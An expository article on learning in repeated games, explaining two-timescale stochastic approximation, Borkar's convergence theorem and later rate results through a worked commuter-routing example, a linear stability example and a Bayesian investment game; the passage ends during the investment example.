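# Learning in games with fast strategies and slow beliefs: two-timescale stochastic approximation

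## Strategies, beliefs and the speed at which each is updated

The theory of learning in games studies how players who meet repeatedly come to play as they do. Its basic object is the *repeated game*, in which the same players play the same game many times, and each repetition is called a *stage*. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a standard question is whether natural procedures will lead players who initially don't know the payoffs to an equilibrium of the stage game.

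Players adjust both a strategy and a belief. A *strategy* is what a player does in a stage, or the probabilities with which the player chooses among actions. A *belief* is the current estimate of whatever is unknown and affects payoffs, usually a probability for each candidate value. The two can change at different speeds. Drivers can switch roads the next morning, while a navigation service may revise its estimate of a road once a month. One can then try to split the problem by holding the belief fixed, working out where strategies settle, and only afterwards letting the belief move. When this split can be justified, the justification comes from two-timescale stochastic approximation, whose basic convergence theorem the engineer Vivek Borkar published in 1997.

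### A game with an unknown in it

In a hypothetical town, commuters can reach the centre by a ring road or a bridge. If a share x uses the bridge, the ring road takes 30 − 10x minutes. Engineers have just changed the traffic signals on the bridge, and nobody knows whether the new timing is good or bad. If it is good, the crossing takes 15 + 10x minutes on average; if it is bad, 35 + 10x.

The unknown here is a *parameter* s with two candidate values. Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2022) study the general version in *Convergence and Stability of Coupled Belief–Strategy Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games*, where s comes from a finite set. Each player i chooses a strategy qᵢ and receives an average payoff uᵢ(q, s) plus random noise, where q is the profile of all players' strategies. The belief θ assigns a probability θ(s) to each candidate s.

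A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against the other players' strategies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every player's strategy is a best response to the others, so nobody gains by changing alone. In *Learning Mixed Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Kreps (1992) describe it as a situation in which players have identical and exactly correct beliefs about one another's strategies. The corresponding concept for a crowd of drivers, each too small to affect the traffic, is *Wardrop equilibrium*, in which no route in use is slower than any other route the drivers could take.

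Commuters who do not know s cannot work out the equilibrium of the true game. What they can work out is the equilibrium of the game they think they face, G(θ), in which each payoff is an average over the candidates, weighted by the belief:

expected payoff of player i = Σ θ(s) · uᵢ(q, s), summed over s.

Let θ be the probability that the timing in the town is bad. The expected crossing time is 15 + 20θ + 10x, which equals the time on the ring road when x = 0.75 − θ.

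| Probability that the timing is bad | Share on the bridge in equilibrium | Expected journey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 22.5 minutes |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 27.5 minutes |
| 3/4 or more | 0 | 30 minutes, all on the ring road |

Real players seldom jump to the equilibrium of G(θ). One of the adjustment rules that Wu and colleagues allow has inertia, meaning that each player's new strategy is a weighted average of the present strategy and a best response. Suppose three quarters of the commuters are on the bridge when the belief rises from 0 to 1/2. The expected travel time is now 32.5 minutes by the bridge and 22.5 by the ring road. Each day some drivers switch to the ring road, fewer each time, until a quarter remain on the bridge. Throughout, θ is a *static belief*, one that stays fixed while strategies change.

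### Data that depend on play

Now let the belief move as well. A navigation app records one crossing time each morning, with normally distributed noise whose standard deviation is 10 minutes, and applies Bayes' rule: it multiplies the odds on "bad" by the ratio of the probability of the reading under "bad" to its probability under "good". How quickly does such evidence accumulate? The measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average evidence per observation, in log-likelihood, by which data favour the true distribution over another. With s₀ for the true parameter and φ(y | q, s) for the probability density of the outcome y when players play q, it is

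D(q, s) = average of log [φ(y | q, s₀) / φ(y | q, s)], with y drawn under s₀.

For two normal distributions with the same spread, D is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance. The two candidate timings differ by 20 minutes, so D = 20² / (2 · 10²) = 2 on any morning when somebody crosses the bridge. On a typical morning of this kind, the app's odds on the wrong timing shrink by a factor of e², about 7.4. On a morning when nobody crosses, D = 0 and the odds do not change.

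Drivers choose roads by what they expect of them, and a road yields readings only when drivers use it, so strategies and the data behind the beliefs depend on each other. Suppose the timing is in fact good and the belief starts at 1/2, so that a quarter of the commuters cross and the crossing takes 17.5 minutes on average. A single reading of 33 minutes or more raises θ to at least 3/4, and noise alone produces such a reading about 6% of the time. The bridge then empties, the app gets no further readings, and the belief stays where it is permanently. Everyone spends 30 minutes on the ring road, although 22.5 minutes was possible.

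Wu and Amin (2019), in *Learning an Unknown Network State in Routing Games*, proved that this is the general pattern for road networks in which drivers play the equilibrium of the current public belief at every stage. Beliefs and traffic converge, and drivers end up with accurate travel times for the roads they use but may remain wrong forever about the others. Macault, Scarsini and Tomala (2020), in *Social Learning in Nonatomic Routing Games*, let the number of travellers vary at random between periods and found that heavy days push drivers onto neglected roads, which is enough for learning in some network layouts but not in others. Fudenberg and He (2026), in *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, study a subtler form of the dependence, in which the travel times that commuters are trying to learn result from other commuters' choices and so can change as those commuters learn.

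A *fixed point* is a belief and a strategy profile where the strategies are an equilibrium for the belief and the data they generate no longer change the belief. One example is the empty bridge with θ at 3/4. Another is the *complete-information fixed point*, where the belief puts probability 1 on the true parameter and three quarters of the town drives over the bridge.

We can bound the probability that the town gets stuck by using a *martingale*, a random sequence whose expected next value equals its current value, such as the fortune of a gambler betting on a fair coin. Wu and colleagues use the fact that the odds on a wrong parameter against the true one form a martingale when the belief follows Bayes' rule at every stage. These odds fall on most mornings, but on a few misleading mornings they rise so steeply that the average stays the same. A martingale that cannot go below zero has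 at most a 1/3 probability of ever tripling. The odds on "bad" start at 1 and have to reach 3 before the bridge empties, so the town gets stuck with probability at most 1/3.

### Running averages and the curve they follow

Bayes' rule is one way to revise an estimate. A simpler one is to keep a running average of the crossing times on the bridge. After n readings the app need not store them all, because

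new estimate = old estimate + (observation − old estimate) / (n + 1).

Readings of 24, 14, 22 and 10 minutes give estimates of 24, 19, 20 and 17.5. The *step size*, the weight an update gives to new information, was 1 for the first reading, then 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. By the hundredth reading it is 1/100, so a reading that differs from the current estimate by ten minutes moves it by six seconds.

This is the simplest case of *stochastic approximation*, which finds a solution by many small corrections, each based on a noisy observation. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced the method in 1951. *An introduction to stochastic approximation* (Combes, 2013) describes their problem as finding the setting at which a system's output hits a target when each measurement of the output contains an error. They proposed adjusting the setting after every measurement, in steps that get smaller, instead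 of averaging many measurements at each setting.

Why should such a jittery sequence be predictable? Split each observation into the true mean μ and an error. The change in the estimate m at one stage is then the step size times (μ − m + error). Now imagine a clock that advances at each stage by the step size and no more. Measured on this clock the estimate has a speed, and apart from the errors that speed is

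dm/dt = μ − m.

The gap between estimate and truth shrinks by a factor of e with every unit of clock time. Clock time advances more slowly with each stage, reaching about 7.5 after a thousand stages and 14.4 after a million. This slowing is also why the errors average out. After a thousand stages, the next unit of clock time takes some 1,700 more. The errors in those 1,700 readings largely cancel, while the distance the estimate moves does not depend on the number of readings. Borkar (2008), in *Stochastic Approximation*, accordingly treats the whole procedure as a "noisy discretization" of a differential equation.

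The argument requires two conditions on the steps. First, they must add up to infinity, or the estimate can stop moving before it reaches the right value. With steps of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the starting guess keeps about 29 per cent of the weight however long the app collects data. Second, the squares of the steps must have a finite sum, so that the accumulated noise settles down. A constant step of 1/10 fails this condition, and the app's estimate would keep fluctuating by about 2.3 minutes indefinitely.

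The target μ of the running average is fixed. In games the target generally moves with the estimate, and the same method covers that case. Borkar's opening example is an urn to which balls are added one at a time, where the chance that the next ball is red is a function p(x) of the current fraction x of red balls. The fraction follows dx/dt = p(x) − x and comes to rest only where p(x) = x. If p(x) rises steeply enough with x, there can be several such points, and the random colours of the early balls influence which one the fraction approaches. *Fictitious play*, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, also has this form. Each player uses the record of the opponent's past actions as a forecast and plays a best response to it. As Combes shows, the forecasts are running averages with step 1/(n + 1), and their target is a best response to the forecasts themselves.

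### Two ways for a belief to be slow

Suppose the strategy x and the belief y both follow recursions of this kind, with step sizes aₙ and bₙ. If the ratio bₙ/aₙ tends to zero, the belief is on the slower timescale. For example, take aₙ = 1/n^0.6 and bₙ = 1/n. Between stage one million and stage two million, the belief's clock advances by 0.7 and the strategy's by about 200, so the strategy has ample time to settle at its resting point for the current belief. *Stochastic Approximation with Two Time Scales* (Borkar, 2024) uses the word *quasi-static* for a variable that changes so slowly that it can be treated as constant when analyzing the fast one. Conversely, to work out how the belief drifts, one assumes that the strategy has already reached its resting point for the current belief.

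A belief can also be slow because it changes infrequently. The app might publish a new estimate after 10 days, then after another 20, then after another 40, each time applying Bayes' rule to all the readings since the last update. Belief updates are *rare* when the number of stages between them grows without limit. The belief stays exactly constant between updates, but may change by a large amount at each one.

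The second scheme resembles an inner loop in a program. Leslie (2025), in *Multiple-timescales learning in games*, describes the usual recipe as fixing one thing, observing for long enough, adapting, and repeating, and recommends two step sizes to avoid deciding how long is enough. In his main examples the strategies are the slow variable and the payoff estimates the fast one, but the modeller can choose which is which. *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* (2020) likewise introduces the two-step-size method as a way to get the effect of a nested loop while running both loops at once.

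The two schemes are different models, so any claim that they have the same effect needs proof in each case. The misleading reading of 33 minutes shows the difference. An app that applies Bayes' rule in full every morning moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.75, and the bridge empties. An app that moves its belief only one hundredth of the way towards the Bayesian answer goes from 0.5 to 0.5025, and the drivers hardly notice. An app that waits ten days pools the reading with nine others. The chance that the ten readings together mislead it badly enough to empty the bridge is about four in ten thousand, compared with six in a hundred for the daily app on its first morning. The daily app and the ten-day app have the same fixed points but different odds of ending at each. Other games show larger differences, and in some the slow-belief model predicts a different resting place.

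To predict the long-run outcome, one can solve the game G(θ) for each fixed belief θ, let the belief drift as though players were always at that solution, and find where the drift ends. This describes the actual process only if strategies settle under each fixed belief, which in some games they never do. If they can settle in more than one place, the belief alone no longer determines what data the players will generate, and the drift has no single direction.

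## Two step sizes: Borkar's convergence theorem and its rates

Solving the game for each fixed belief, and only then letting the belief drift, is a shortcut. In 1997 Borkar gave conditions under which it leads to the right answer. His theorem concerns two coupled recursions, one for a fast variable x and one for a slow variable y. In a learning model of the kind discussed here, x stands for the players' strategies and y for the belief:

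change in x at stage n = a(n) · [h(x, y) + M]

change in y at stage n = b(n) · [g(x, y) + N]

Here x and y are the current values x(n) and y(n), the functions h and g give the average direction in which each variable moves, and M and N are random errors that differ from stage to stage. The ratio b(n)/a(n) tends to zero. For example, with a(n) = n^(−2/3) and b(n) = 1/n, the ratio is n^(−1/3), so a surprise of a given size moves the strategies 10 times as far as the belief at stage 1,000 and 100 times as far at stage 1,000,000.

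### The theorem

The conditions, as Borkar restated them in 2024, are these:

- The functions h and g are *Lipschitz*, meaning that a change in the inputs changes the output by at most a fixed multiple of that change.
- The steps a(n) and b(n) each add up to infinity, their squares have finite sums, and b(n)/a(n) tends to zero.
- The errors M and N average zero given everything that has happened up to stage n, and their variance is at most a constant times 1 + |x|² + |y|².
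- With probability 1, x(n) and y(n) stay bounded.
- For every fixed y, the equation dx/dt = h(x, y) has a single stable rest point λ(y), which x approaches from every starting point, and λ is itself Lipschitz.
- The equation dy/dt = g(λ(y), y) has a single stable rest point y*, which y approaches from every starting point.

Under these conditions (x(n), y(n)) converges to (λ(y*), y*) with probability 1.

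The town with the ring road and the bridge fits this form after some changes. Let the app estimate a single number y, the time it takes to cross an empty bridge, whose true value is 15 minutes, and let it keep y between 10 and 35. If a share x of the commuters crosses, they expect the bridge to take y + 20x − 30 minutes longer than the ring road. Commuters who all switched at the slightest difference would make h jump. Suppose instead that they respond smoothly, as in the models that Leslie discusses, so that the share who prefer the bridge is

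β(x, y) = 1 / (1 + exp(y + 20x − 30)).

Half the commuters prefer the bridge when the two roads seem equally fast, and about one in twenty do when the bridge seems three minutes slower. Each morning a fraction a(n) of the commuters reconsider their route, so h(x, y) = β(x, y) − x. The app subtracts the congestion delay of 10x from the crossing times and weights each morning in proportion to the number of cars, so g(x, y) = x · (15 − y).

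For each estimate y, exactly one share λ(y) of commuters on the bridge is a fixed point. It is 71% at y = 15, 11% at y = 30 and 0.6% at y = 35. Some commuters cross whatever the estimate is, so the belief's drift λ(y) · (15 − y) is zero only at y = 15. The estimate therefore converges to its true value of 15, and the share on the bridge converges to 71%. This is slightly below the three quarters of the exact equilibrium because a few drivers always take the slower road.

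### How the proof works

Differential equations offer a simpler version of the same problem. A *singularly perturbed* system is a pair of equations

dx/dt = h(x, y), dy/dt = ε · g(x, y),

where ε is a small positive number. As ε shrinks, y comes to a standstill on a clock that suits x. On a clock that suits y, x is always at its resting point. In the two recursions the ratio b(n)/a(n) plays the part of ε, with the difference that it goes on shrinking as the game continues.

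The proof therefore uses two clocks, which Faizal and Borkar (2023) call algorithmic timescales in *Functional Central Limit Theorem for Two Timescale Stochastic Approximation*. At stage n, the fast clock advances by a(n) and the slow clock by b(n). With a(n) = n^(−2/3) and b(n) = 1/n, the fast clock reaches about 28 at stage 1,000 and 298 at stage 1,000,000, while the slow clock reaches about 7.5 and 14.4.

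Begin with the fast clock. Leslie's presentation of the proof rewrites the belief's recursion so that it has the same step size as the strategies' recursion:

change in y at stage n = a(n) · [b(n)/a(n)] · [g(x, y) + N].

On the fast clock, the belief's update carries the factor b(n)/a(n), which tends to zero. Over a stretch of T units, the belief's average movement is therefore at most a constant times T times the largest value of b(n)/a(n) in that stretch. In the limit the pair follows dx/dt = h(x, y) and dy/dt = 0. Starting from stage 1,000,000, ten units on the fast clock take about 103,000 stages. If strategies close their gap at rate 1, the gap shrinks by a factor of about 22,000 in that time, while the slow clock advances by only 0.1. Starting from stage 1,000, the same ten units advance the slow clock by almost 0.9, so the belief is not yet close to static.

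The accumulated effect of the errors on the strategies, the sum of a(n) · M over the stages so far, is a martingale. It converges because the squares of the steps have a finite sum and the variables stay bounded, so the total contribution of the errors after stage n tends to zero as n grows. Over any fixed length of time on the fast clock, the strategies therefore come ever closer to a solution of dx/dt = h(x, y) with y held constant. Every such solution converges to λ(y), so the gap between x(n) and λ(y(n)) tends to zero.

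On the slow timescale, the term g(x(n), y(n)) in the belief's recursion can be written as g(λ(y(n)), y(n)) plus a correction. Because g is Lipschitz, the correction is at most a constant times the gap between x(n) and λ(y(n)), which has just been shown to vanish. This leaves a recursion in y alone, with one step size and a disturbance that tends to zero, so the ordinary theory of stochastic approximation applies. The belief converges to y*, and since λ is continuous, the strategies converge to λ(y*).

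Faizal and Borkar quote a more general form of the theorem, from the 2022 edition of Borkar's textbook, that does not require the slow equation to have a single rest point. The strategies still approach λ(y), but the belief approaches an *internally chain transitive* set, meaning that one can get from any point of the set to any other by following the slow equation and occasionally making arbitrarily small jumps. A single rest point is such a set, and so is a closed cycle. Which set the belief approaches may depend on chance.

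### What each condition prevents

A sharp best response violates the Lipschitz condition on h. If every commuter switched as soon as the other road became a second faster, the direction of movement would reverse abruptly at the equilibrium, and dx/dt = h(x, y) would not have solutions in the usual sense. The condition also limits growth, which rules out equations such as dx/dt = x², whose solution starting at x = 1 reaches infinity after one unit of time.

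The Lipschitz condition on λ keeps the strategies' target from jumping. The 2020 thesis *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise* notes that Borkar needed it to relate the stage-by-stage recursion to its differential equation. In the town, a change of one minute in the estimate moves the equilibrium share by less than five percentage points, so the target moves slowly when the belief does. If λ jumped at some value of y, a tiny revision of the belief there could repeatedly leave the strategies far from their target. Chandak (2025), in *Non-Expansive Mappings in Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, derives the property from assumptions on the game instead of assuming it. If the distance between the responses to any two strategy profiles is at most μ < 1 times the distance between the profiles, then λ is Lipschitz with constant L/(1 − μ), where L is the Lipschitz constant of h and g.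 When μ is close to 1, a small revision of the belief can move the target a long way.

As in a single recursion, the conditions on the sums of the steps keep each variable from stopping short of its rest point or fluctuating forever.

Errors with a nonzero average move the rest point. If the app's timer ran a minute slow, y would settle at 14 and the commuters would play the equilibrium for 14. Errors that average zero over a year can still be predictable from one day to the next, as when rain on Tuesday makes rain on Wednesday likely. The condition as stated excludes these too, but later versions of the theorem allow them. In those versions the disturbance can follow a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on its present state, and h and g are replaced by their averages over the chain's long-run distribution. Faizal and Borkar also let the strategies and the belief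 influence the chain, as would happen if jams lasted longer on days when more people drove.

Boundedness holds automatically when x and y consist of probabilities. For prices, quantities and payoff estimates, Borkar notes that one usually has to prove it separately. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, proves boundedness instead of assuming it. He uses *Lyapunov functions*, which are never negative, equal zero only at the rest point and fall along every solution of the equation. One such function measures how far the slow variable is from its rest point, and another how far the fast variable is from λ(y). Vidyasagar shows that on average a weighted sum of the two rises from one stage to the next by at most small amounts with a finite total. By a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund, a non-negative random quantity with this property converges, so both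 variables stay bounded. The proof assumes that the fast and slow equations both approach their rest points exponentially fast. It also allows biased observations if the bias fades quickly enough, but Vidyasagar warns that such arguments work poorly when there are several rest points.

The uniqueness of λ(y) gives the slow equation a definite right-hand side, which is missing when strategies cycle or can settle in several places.

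In the town, y* is not unique if the commuters respond sharply. The empty bridge is then a trap again, and every estimate from 30 to 35 is a rest point, as is the true value of 15.

With smooth responses the theorem applies, but it does not give the time that convergence takes. At y = 35 only 0.6% of the commuters cross, and the estimate falls by about 0.12 minutes per unit of slow time. Getting from 35 to 34 takes nearly six units, which with b(n) = 1/n means that the number of mornings has to grow about three-hundredfold.

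### Separation can create stability

It is natural to think of the slow-belief assumption as a simplification that leaves the long-run outcome alone. A linear example shows that the relative speed can decide whether there is convergence at all. Let

dx/dt = −x − 3y, dy/dt = r · (x + 2y),

where r is the speed of y relative to x. On its own y runs away from zero, because of the term 2y. Only x can hold it back. For a fixed y, x settles at λ(y) = −3y, and substituting this gives the reduced equation dy/dt = r · (−3y + 2y) = −ry, which leads back to zero.

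The reduced equation assumes that x has had time to respond. To find out when it has, we can use the standard test for a linear system in two variables. All solutions return to zero exactly when the sum of the diagonal coefficients is negative and the determinant is positive. Here the sum is 2r − 1 and the determinant is −2r + 3r = r, so the system is stable for r between 0 and 1/2.

| Speed r of y | Behaviour of the full system | Rate of return to zero | Rate according to dy/dt = −ry |
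|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spirals outward, doubling every 1.4 units of time | none | 1 |
| 1/2 | cycles for ever | none | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | returns to zero | 0.155 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | returns to zero | 0.0103 | 0.01 |

At equal speeds the reduced equation predicts the wrong outcome. At r = 0.1 it predicts the right outcome but underestimates the rate by 35%, and at r = 0.01 it is accurate to about 3%. Vidyasagar observes that the same thing happens in actor–critic learning, where one variable estimates payoffs and another adjusts behaviour. There, the equations can be unstable at equal speeds and stable once ε is small enough. He gives an explicit threshold for ε, which is higher when each part is pulled more strongly towards rest and lower when the two parts disturb each other more.

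In practice, players and modellers do not know the threshold. If the ratio of the step sizes in the linear example stayed at 0.6, the variables would diverge however small the steps became. In *Convergence Rate of Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, Konda and Tsitsiklis (2004) note that the permissible ratio depends on functions that are typically unknown, and that letting the ratio tend to zero is the safe choice. With steps of n^(−2/3) and 1/n, the ratio is below 1/2 from the ninth stage onwards.

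### Waiting, and the rates in the linear case

The obvious alternative is an inner loop, in which the slow variable waits until the fast one has nearly settled. Konda and Tsitsiklis call this sound but note that the gaps between updates have to keep growing. A fixed waiting time leaves an error of fixed size in the fast variable, and that error passes into the slow one. If the error comes from noise like that in the app's readings, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes, averaging over 100 mornings reduces it to one minute, and reducing it to a tenth of a minute takes 10,000 mornings. Two step sizes avoid the wait because both variables change at every stage and the separation between their speeds grows automatically.

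For linear h and g, Konda and Tsitsiklis worked out how fast the errors shrink. Their stability condition, a general form of the one in the example, requires both the fast equation for each fixed y and the reduced equation to return to rest. The mean squared error is then of order b(n) for the slow variable and of order a(n) for the fast variable, measured from its moving target. If we add independent noise of variance 1 to both lines of the example and use steps n^(−2/3) and 1/n, their formulas give a variance of 2/n for y and a(n)/2 for the gap between x and −3y. After a million stages, the typical error is about 0.0014 for the belief and 0.007 for the gap.

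The choice of a(n) does not affect the long-run variance of the slow variable y, as long as b(n)/a(n) tends to zero. The variance is the same as if we solved the fast equation exactly at every stage, with that stage's noise included. Konda and Tsitsiklis also prove that the error of y, divided by the square root of b(n), approaches a normal distribution.

In the linear case, a single step size can do as well as two if one multiplies the updates by the best possible matrix, but choosing that matrix requires knowing the system. With b(n) = 1/n, the slow variable's mean squared error shrinks like 1/n only if the pull on it is stronger than 1/2. If the pull has strength q, the starting error shrinks like n^(−q), so at q = 0.1 about a quarter of it is left after a million stages.

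Faizal and Borkar studied the fluctuations in the nonlinear case, with an even slower belief whose step b(n) is at most a(n)^(3/2). For example, a(n) = n^(−0.6) and b(n) = n^(−0.95) meet this condition. When divided by the square root of a(n), the strategies' fluctuations behave like a diffusion, while the belief's fluctuations follow an ordinary differential equation driven by those of the strategies. The belief's own observation errors are too small to matter on that scale.

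### What contraction asks of a game

To get rates for nonlinear systems, most researchers assume *contraction*. The strategies move on average in the direction h(x, y) = f(x, y) − x, towards the point f(x, y). The map f is a contraction in x if there is a constant λ < 1 such that, for all x₁, x₂ and y, the distance between f(x₁, y) and f(x₂, y) is at most λ times the distance between x₁ and x₂.

In a game, f(x, y) might be the profile of smoothed best responses to x under the belief y. Under the assumption, if two groups of players start from different strategy profiles and everyone responds, the responses are closer together than the starting profiles were. This must hold for every possible belief, including badly mistaken ones. For any given belief, the assumption rules out cycles and more than one equilibrium, since two equilibria would stay as far apart as they were.

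Even the town example is not a contraction. When the two roads are about equally fast, one more percentage point of commuters on the bridge reduces the share who want to be there by five points, so responses can be further apart than the strategies themselves. But players who adjust in small steps do not overshoot. For them, the relevant condition is that x − β(x, y) rises with x at some minimum rate, a property called *strong monotonicity*. In the town it rises at a rate between 1 and 6, because crowding makes the bridge less attractive. Chandak (2025), in *O(1/k) Finite-Time Bound for Non-Linear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, notes that contraction and strong monotonicity are interchangeable after a change of scale. For example, if the commuters move only a sixth of the way towards their preferred shares, the resulting map is a contraction with factor 5/6.

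A contraction is therefore easier to obtain when people avoid crowds than when they seek company. Suppose a ferry replaces the bridge and runs more often when it has more passengers, so that it takes 10 − 20x minutes longer than the road. The smoothed response then has three resting points, with almost nobody, half the town, or almost everybody on the ferry, so no change of scale can make it a contraction.

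Most of the rate results require contraction of the slow part too. If the players settle into the equilibrium for each of two beliefs, and each belief is updated with the data its own equilibrium generates, the updated beliefs must be closer together than the original ones. This is a strong requirement for learning, because a mistaken belief can discourage the behaviour that would correct it. In the town, the estimate moves back towards 15 at speed λ(y) · (y − 15). That is 2.5 minutes per unit of slow time when the estimate is 20 and 3.0 when it is 24, but only 1.6 when it is 30 and 0.12 when it is 35. Two estimates above about 24 move apart, because the larger one keeps more cars off the bridge and so is corrected more slowly. The town therefore fails the contraction condition, although it satisfies every condition of Borkar's theorem.

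### Rates under contraction

With both contractions in place, the best bound on the mean squared error under true separation was for some time of order n^(−2/3). The reason for the exponent is visible in a result by Chandak, Haque and Bambos (2025), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with Arbitrary Norm Contractions*. They bound the error by a constant times

a(n) + b(n)² / a(n)².

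One can read a(n) as the effect of noise, since the strategies fluctuate around their target with a variance proportional to their step size. The other term comes from lag. At each stage, the belief shifts the target by an amount of order b(n) and the strategies close a fraction of order a(n) of the gap, so they trail the target by about b(n)/a(n). With b(n) = 1/n and a(n) = n^(−c), the variance is of order n^(−c) and the squared lag is of order n^(−2(1−c)). Larger strategy steps reduce the lag but increase the variance, and the two terms balance at c = 2/3.

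Chandak and colleagues proved this rate for noise that follows a Markov chain and for contraction in any measure of distance, whereas earlier work required contraction in Euclidean distance. They applied the result to strongly monotone games in which the players share a constraint, such as a cap on total traffic. Players adjust their actions quickly while a price on the constraint adjusts slowly, and the error again falls like n^(−2/3). If the slow update has no noise, the rate improves to 1/n.

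Chandak then removed the limit of 2/3 for Euclidean contractions. He traced it to the way earlier proofs had handled the noise in the slow recursion, which has the same variance at every stage. His proof leaves the recursion unchanged but splits y into a running average of that noise, whose variance falls like 1/n, and a remainder, which moves much more smoothly and is easier for x to follow. The mean squared error is then of order n^(−c) for any c below 1, and of order 1/n when both steps are of order 1/n with a constant ratio between them.

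The constant ratio gives the better rate, but choosing the steps requires knowledge of the game. The ratio must lie below a threshold that depends on the game, as in the linear example, and b(n) must be large enough relative to the strength of the slow contraction. Under true separation one can choose the steps without knowing the game, but the exponent in the rate is slightly below 1.

Could the belief do better than n^(−c) while the strategies jitter at that level? Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, found that it depends on how smoothly the belief's drift responds to the strategies. Suppose the bridge takes 15 + 10x² minutes, and the app corrects its readings for the share of commuters it expects, not for the actual one. If the actual share jitters around the expected one with variance v, the readings are on average 10v minutes too long.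 Errors that always point the same way do not cancel, so they end up in the belief. In a simplified model of the neighbourhood of the rest point, Sarkar and Aggarwal bound the belief's mean squared error by a constant times

n^(−1) + n^(−c(1+ρ)),

where ρ measures smoothness. A smooth curve, as in the bridge example, has ρ = 1. The second term is then smaller than the first for every c above 1/2, and the belief converges at the rate 1/n although the strategies do not. If the drift has a kink at the equilibrium, ρ is 0 and the rate is n^(−c). They also construct an example in which the belief does no better than the bound, so the loss is real for the plain recursion. In their simplified model a third variable, running at an intermediate speed, can estimate the bias and subtract it, which restores 1/n. Doing the same in an actual game is harder, because it requires observing how far the strategies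 are from an equilibrium that nobody knows.

These bounds apply to an average over many hypothetical runs of the same game, but a group of players plays only one run. Vidyasagar therefore argues for results that hold for almost every run. He proves that with b(n) of order 1/n and a(n) decaying only slightly more slowly, the squared errors shrink faster than n^(−η) with probability 1, for every η below 1. *Concentration bounds for two time scale stochastic approximation* (2018) studies how likely the variables are to follow the path predicted by the differential equations.

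### When the slow part does not contract

For games such as the town, where a belief can hold back its own correction, we can turn to *Finite-Time Concentration and Convergence Rates for Projected Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Borkar and Moulines, 2026), which assumes contraction only for the strategies. The belief has to stay within a bounded region with flat sides, as probabilities do by definition and as the app's estimate does between 10 and 35 minutes. Instead of contraction, the belief needs a Lyapunov function that falls by at least some minimum amount over every interval of slow time of a fixed length.

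The town meets this requirement. The distance from the truth, |y − 15|, shrinks at a rate of at least 0.6% per unit of slow time at every y, because at least that share of the commuters cross. If the reading errors are bounded, the results of Singh and colleagues apply, so the strategies' distance from λ(y) and the belief's distance from the truth both fall, with probability 1, at a rate that can come arbitrarily close to n^(−1/3). This corresponds to the earlier n^(−2/3) rate for squared distances.

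This rate requires b(n) to shrink more slowly than 1/n. The slow clock then grows like a power of n, so even a weak pull has time to take effect. With b(n) = 1/n, the clock grows only like the logarithm of n, and the guaranteed exponent for the belief cannot exceed the strength of the pull. The guarantee weakens further if the pull fades near the rest point. For example, if the belief returns at a speed proportional to the square of its distance from the truth, the exponent for that distance drops from 1/3 to 1/7.

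Sometimes the data cannot single out one belief. Suppose the bridge has two sets of traffic lights, and the app estimates a delay for each but observes only the total. It will learn the total, but the split between the two estimates stays where it started. Two beliefs with different splits neither approach each other nor move apart, so the slow map is *non-expansive* but not a contraction. For such maps, Chandak showed that the belief converges with probability 1 to the set of fixed points. He could no longer bound the distance to one particular solution, so he measured progress by the residual, the amount by which the belief would still change if the strategies were at equilibrium. Its mean square falls almost as fast as n^(−1/4) when a(n) is close to n^(−1/2) and b(n) is close to n^(−3/4).

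| Result | What it assumes about the slow part | Bound on the squared error | Typical error after a million stages, constants aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konda and Tsitsiklis | linear | 1/n for the belief | 0.001 |
| Chandak and colleagues | contraction in any norm, Markov noise | n^(−2/3) | 0.01 |
| Chandak, steps n^(−0.9) and 1/n | contraction | n^(−0.9) | 0.002 |
| Chandak, constant ratio of steps | contraction | 1/n | 0.001 |
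| Singh and colleagues | steady fall of a Lyapunov function | almost n^(−2/3) | 0.01 |
| Chandak, non-expansive maps | distances do not grow | almost n^(−1/4), for the residual | 0.2 |

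## A platform that updates a public belief as players adapt

In Borkar's theorem, the belief is slow because its step size shrinks faster than that of the strategies. A navigation app that applies Bayes' rule in full has no such step size, and a single reading can change its belief a lot. In a 2025 *Mathematics of Operations Research* paper on coupled beliefs and strategies, Wu and colleagues proved that both can still converge, even if the belief changes at every stage.

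### The model

As in the town, payoffs depend on a parameter s with finitely many candidate values, but there are now finitely many players, and each chooses a strategy from a closed, bounded and convex set, for example an investment between 0 and 1. A platform starts with a belief that gives every candidate a positive probability. It publishes a new belief at certain stages, which may be fixed in advance or random, and applies Bayes' rule to everything that has happened since the last update:

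new θ(s) = old θ(s) · Π φ(y | q, s), divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates.

The product Π runs over the stages since the last update, each with its own strategies q and payoffs y. Multiplying these factors together at the end gives the same result as applying them one at a time, so the published belief is what it would have been with an update at every stage. The number of stages between updates is finite and can vary, but it does not have to grow.

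The simplest example is an investment game for two players. Each unit invested returns r = s + q₁ + q₂ + noise, and investing qᵢ costs 3qᵢ². The baseline return s is 0, 1 or 2, and its true value is 1. Player 1's average payoff is therefore q₁(s − 2q₁ + q₂). The best response to q₂ is (E[s] + q₂)/4, where E[s] is the mean of s under the public belief, and in equilibrium both players invest E[s]/3. The platform can update the belief from the total investment and the return alone, because the return minus the total investment is s plus noise.

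An earlier version of the paper, Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies*, starts this game with investments of 1 and 0 and with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for the three candidates. The variance of the noise is 3, 5 or 10, depending on whether s is 0, 1 or 2. Suppose that the platform updates after three stages, in which the return minus the total investment was 3, −1 and 4. The probabilities change to 0.13, 0.70 and 0.17. If both players always choose a best response to the other's last investment, play goes as follows:

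| Stage | E[s] | Investment of player 1 | Investment of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
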